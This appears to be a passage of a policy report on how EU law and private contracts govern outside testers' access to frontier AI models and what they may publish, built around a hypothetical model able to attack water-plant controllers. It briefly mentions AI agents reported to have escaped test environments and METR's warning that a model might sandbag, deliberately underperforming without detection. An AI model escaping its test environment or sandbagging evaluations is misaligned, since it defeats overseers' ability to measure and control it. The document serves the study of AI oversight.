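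Ministers have also issued their own warnings. The UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), sent a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, told business leaders that the institute had found the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than its predecessors. Such a letter might persuade a water company to take security more seriously, but its engineers couldn't use it to work out which controller to disconnect.

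This assumes that the institute gets the model. If the White House asked for 30 days first, the British testers would have about a month left. If the developer restricted the model to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, they could not test it. British plants with the same controllers would then depend on a warning from Washington, and American officials might have classified the finding.

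## Access by EU law and by private contract

The European Union, unlike Britain, has a legal right to test models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a developer's model and fine a company that refuses. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research get only the access that a developer grants them by contract, but some publish how long they had to test a model and what they received in return, which government testers rarely do.

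### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives the Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission exercises these powers mostly through its AI Office.

Under Article 91 of the act, the Commission can request the documents a developer must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. It must explain the purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If a developer had run its own test on a simulated water plant, the Commission could ask for the records.

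*Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office may do this when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

Source code is an odd example, because a model's abilities depend mainly on its weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* settled in July 2026 that the Commission may request weights too. Testers may also ask for every level of access the developer's own employees have, and the developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the test. The Commission could therefore ask for a model with reduced safeguards if the developer's staff already use one, but it is less clear whether it could make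 a developer build one.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential. Testers could then use the model to attack a simulated water plant without showing the developer which weaknesses worry European governments. No published American or British agreement gives testers as much confidentiality.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. A determined company could probably prolong the dispute until after the model's launch. In urgent cases, the Commission can order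 interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement and sees a risk of serious damage.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically exclude an expert, but the rule could be awkward because evaluators learn how to test frontier models largely by working with the companies that build them. The developer may object to an expert who fails the criteria but can't choose a replacement.

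### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received them. More than 30 companies received a separate set about copyright and training data.

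In September, the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), a summary of a Heise report in the German trade publication etailment. Without such environments, the Commission could make little use of a right to a developer's weights.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened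 in Europe.

Accounts published by early December described only requests for information, and none reported that the Commission had used Article 92 to demand access to a model.

### No duty to publish

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires anyone involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, as well as public and national security interests (*Article 78 Confidentiality*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

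Article 78 has an exception for the cases listed in article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include exercising freedom of expression and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. This exception might help an employee who revealed that a developer had hidden a dangerous result from the Commission, but it doesn't oblige the Commission to reveal anything.

The confidentiality rules also don't limit the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission could probably use this to alert national cybersecurity agencies to the water-plant finding. It may also share confidential information with regulators in other countries, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. CAISI and UK AISI might not qualify even with such an arrangement, because neither is a regulator.

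Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. It could publish a summary without the developer's secrets, or nothing. If it has opened proceedings that may lead to a fine, it can disclose information a company claims is confidential when there is an "overriding interest" in doing so. It must first give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week.

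The developer has much stronger rights to see the evidence against it. After receiving preliminary findings, it can ask for the documents they mention, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the evidence without redactions, if they promise not to pass it on. A journalist would have to use the EU's general law on access to documents. Under that law, the Commission can refuse to release documents if disclosure would harm an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing them.

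So Europeans could pay for a test that their own law made possible and never learn the result.

### What private evaluators disclose about their terms

Private evaluators' contracts are mostly secret too. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, described transparency in the field as "quite poor overall right now" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Several organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard of "minimum operating conditions" that includes questions about test conditions and the evaluator's conflicts of interest.

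SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, used AEF-1 to report on its work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had agreed to five business days of access before release. SecureBio narrowed its tests to fit that schedule, then received only four days. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, the same figure as in the EU's code of practice. The disclosure let readers judge how much weight to give SecureBio's results, though it didn't get SecureBio more time.

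Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

Evaluators may also receive too little information about the model. When METR tested OpenAI's o3, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model might have deliberately performed badly without METR noticing. METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, cites this as a reason for giving testers access to a model's weights and infrastructure.

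METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it gets free use of their products and access to unreleased models. METR has disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator that charged a fee would have a stronger reason, because it would need the developer's next contract to pay its staff. Apollo Research bars employees from evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest, and refuses work that would misrepresent its results. These sensible rules cover Apollo's own conduct, but they don't show what a developer may remove from a draft.

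METR was unusually frank in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, disclosing that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR added that this was not true of its other published reports.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator that refuses bad terms may get no access, and the developer can then look for a less demanding one. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report series from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the Forum's members as using third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the developers.

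European law may improve the evaluators' position. Virkkunen told reporters that developers of very capable models are obliged to use outside experts, while NPR described this as only a recommendation. The act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, but the commitment to use outside evaluators is in the code of practice, which is voluntary and allows exceptions. The AI Office is also developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. If developers needed an evaluator with a good score, they would have fewer to choose from, and those evaluators could negotiate better terms.

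### The pledges to embed evaluators

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. NPR called it the field's first partnership of this kind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was interested in a similar arrangement. Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord and pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This pledge is weaker than Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, because an outside auditor could visit once a year and see only what the company had prepared.

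Embedding should help with the problems SecureBio and METR described. An evaluator inside the company doesn't have to wait for a model to be nearly finished, and can read internal incident records or ask an engineer why a test was dropped. But embedding also makes independence harder to maintain. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, and the two companies' announcements didn't address the possible conflict of interest.

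The more an evaluator sees, the more a developer will want to control what the evaluator publishes. The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions for embedding evaluators, and Apollo Research has published its own principles. The AI Office has not settled on any conditions. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November for a workshop in January 2027, asks experts what publication rights would be reasonable, and on what grounds and for how long a developer might delay a report.

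### Three publication clauses

A contract can require the developer's approval before the evaluator publishes anything. This protects secrets that neither party foresaw when signing, so a cautious developer may share more under such a clause, as OpenAI apparently did with METR. But the clause also lets the developer suppress a report for any reason. An outright refusal might cause a public row, so the developer is more likely to keep asking for small changes until the evaluator runs out of time or patience. The clause also makes favourable reports less convincing, since readers can't tell how many unfavourable ones the developer blocked. METR at least warned readers in its disclosure to allow for this.

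Alternatively, the developer may have a fixed period to remove listed kinds of information, as in the NIST consortium's 30-day review. This protects model weights, hidden instructions and the wording of an attack, while leaving the conclusion to the evaluator. If the list includes "non-public information about the model", it covers nearly everything in a pre-release report, giving the developer a veto. A developer could also use a narrow list to mislead. For example, if the model took over the water plant in nine of ten attempts and the developer removed the number of attempts as a detail of the test method, readers would learn only that the attack was possible.

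One remedy is for the report to show where the developer removed something and whether the missing material affects the conclusions, an idea the AI Office raises in its call. The contract should also name someone to settle disputes over the list. Otherwise a small nonprofit may give in as soon as the developer's lawyers threaten to sue. The length of the review also matters, because if an evaluator gets access a week before launch and the developer then has 30 days to read the draft, customers will receive the model before the report.

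Software security researchers commonly use a third kind of clause, which lets them publish once the company has had time to fix the flaw. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. The delay protects users from an attack that still works, and the deadline stops the company from postponing the repair indefinitely. An AI developer could abuse such a clause by blocking the exact prompt that the evaluator used and announcing that it had fixed the problem. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing, but a contract for four days of access is too short for such a cycle.

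Evaluators can abuse this clause as well. An evaluator seeking publicity might exaggerate a flaw, or publish the full method the day the period ended even if the developer was close to a real fix. The clause also works poorly for findings about a model's general abilities, because removing the model's skill at hacking might make it worse at ordinary programming. In the water-plant case, the maker of the controllers isn't a party to the contract, so the deadline wouldn't bind it.

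For most tests of dangerous capabilities, a short list of what may be removed and a firm deadline for review seem the best of these terms. The evaluator could publish the success rate and test conditions once the review ended, and hold back the method for as long as it would help an attacker. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives similar advice, recommending maximum transparency by default and enough detail for others to judge a test's quality and limits.

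### The water-plant finding under EU law

The Commission might have no right to run the test two months before release. The act excludes research, testing and development of models before they go on the market, so the developer could argue that Article 92 doesn't apply yet. The Commission could answer that its interim measures include keeping a model off the market, a power that would make little sense if the Commission always had to wait for a release. But those measures require evidence of an infringement, and a worrying ability isn't necessarily an infringement. If the developer launched in the United States first, European testers might have to wait longer.

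If the Commission did get access and its testers made the finding, the developer might, unusually, not be the first to know. The testers could have switched off the developer's logs, and the rules don't require the Commission to share results immediately. The Commission would have good reason to tell the developer soon, since only the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards. If the developer did too little, the Commission could restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

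National authorities could warn water companies and the maker of the controllers without naming the model. The public would find out only if the Commission chose to publish the result or someone leaked it. If the Commission kept the model off the market, Europeans would notice that they couldn't buy it, but they might not learn why.

### The water-plant finding under a private contract

Suppose a private evaluator tests the model two months before release, with the four business days that SecureBio received and an approval clause like the one METR described. If the evaluator already had a simulated plant and the model took over its controllers, the evaluator would tell the developer but could tell nobody else unless the contract made an exception.

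The Freedom of Information Act wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover a private organisation's own records. An employee could go to the government in confidence. US trade secrets law protects people who do this to report a suspected violation of the law, but building a model that can attack a water plant may not be illegal. The developer could mention the finding in its system card, describe it vaguely as "elevated cyber capability", or leave it out.

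A better contract would let the evaluator warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the controllers' maker at once, without identifying the model. It would also let the evaluator publish the success rate after a 30-day review limited to listed secrets. The plants' operators could then start work almost two months before the launch, and customers could read the result a month before they could use the model. The warning would do the developer very little harm. The report might reduce its sales, but a developer could avoid this by hiring an evaluator that didn't ask for the right to publish.
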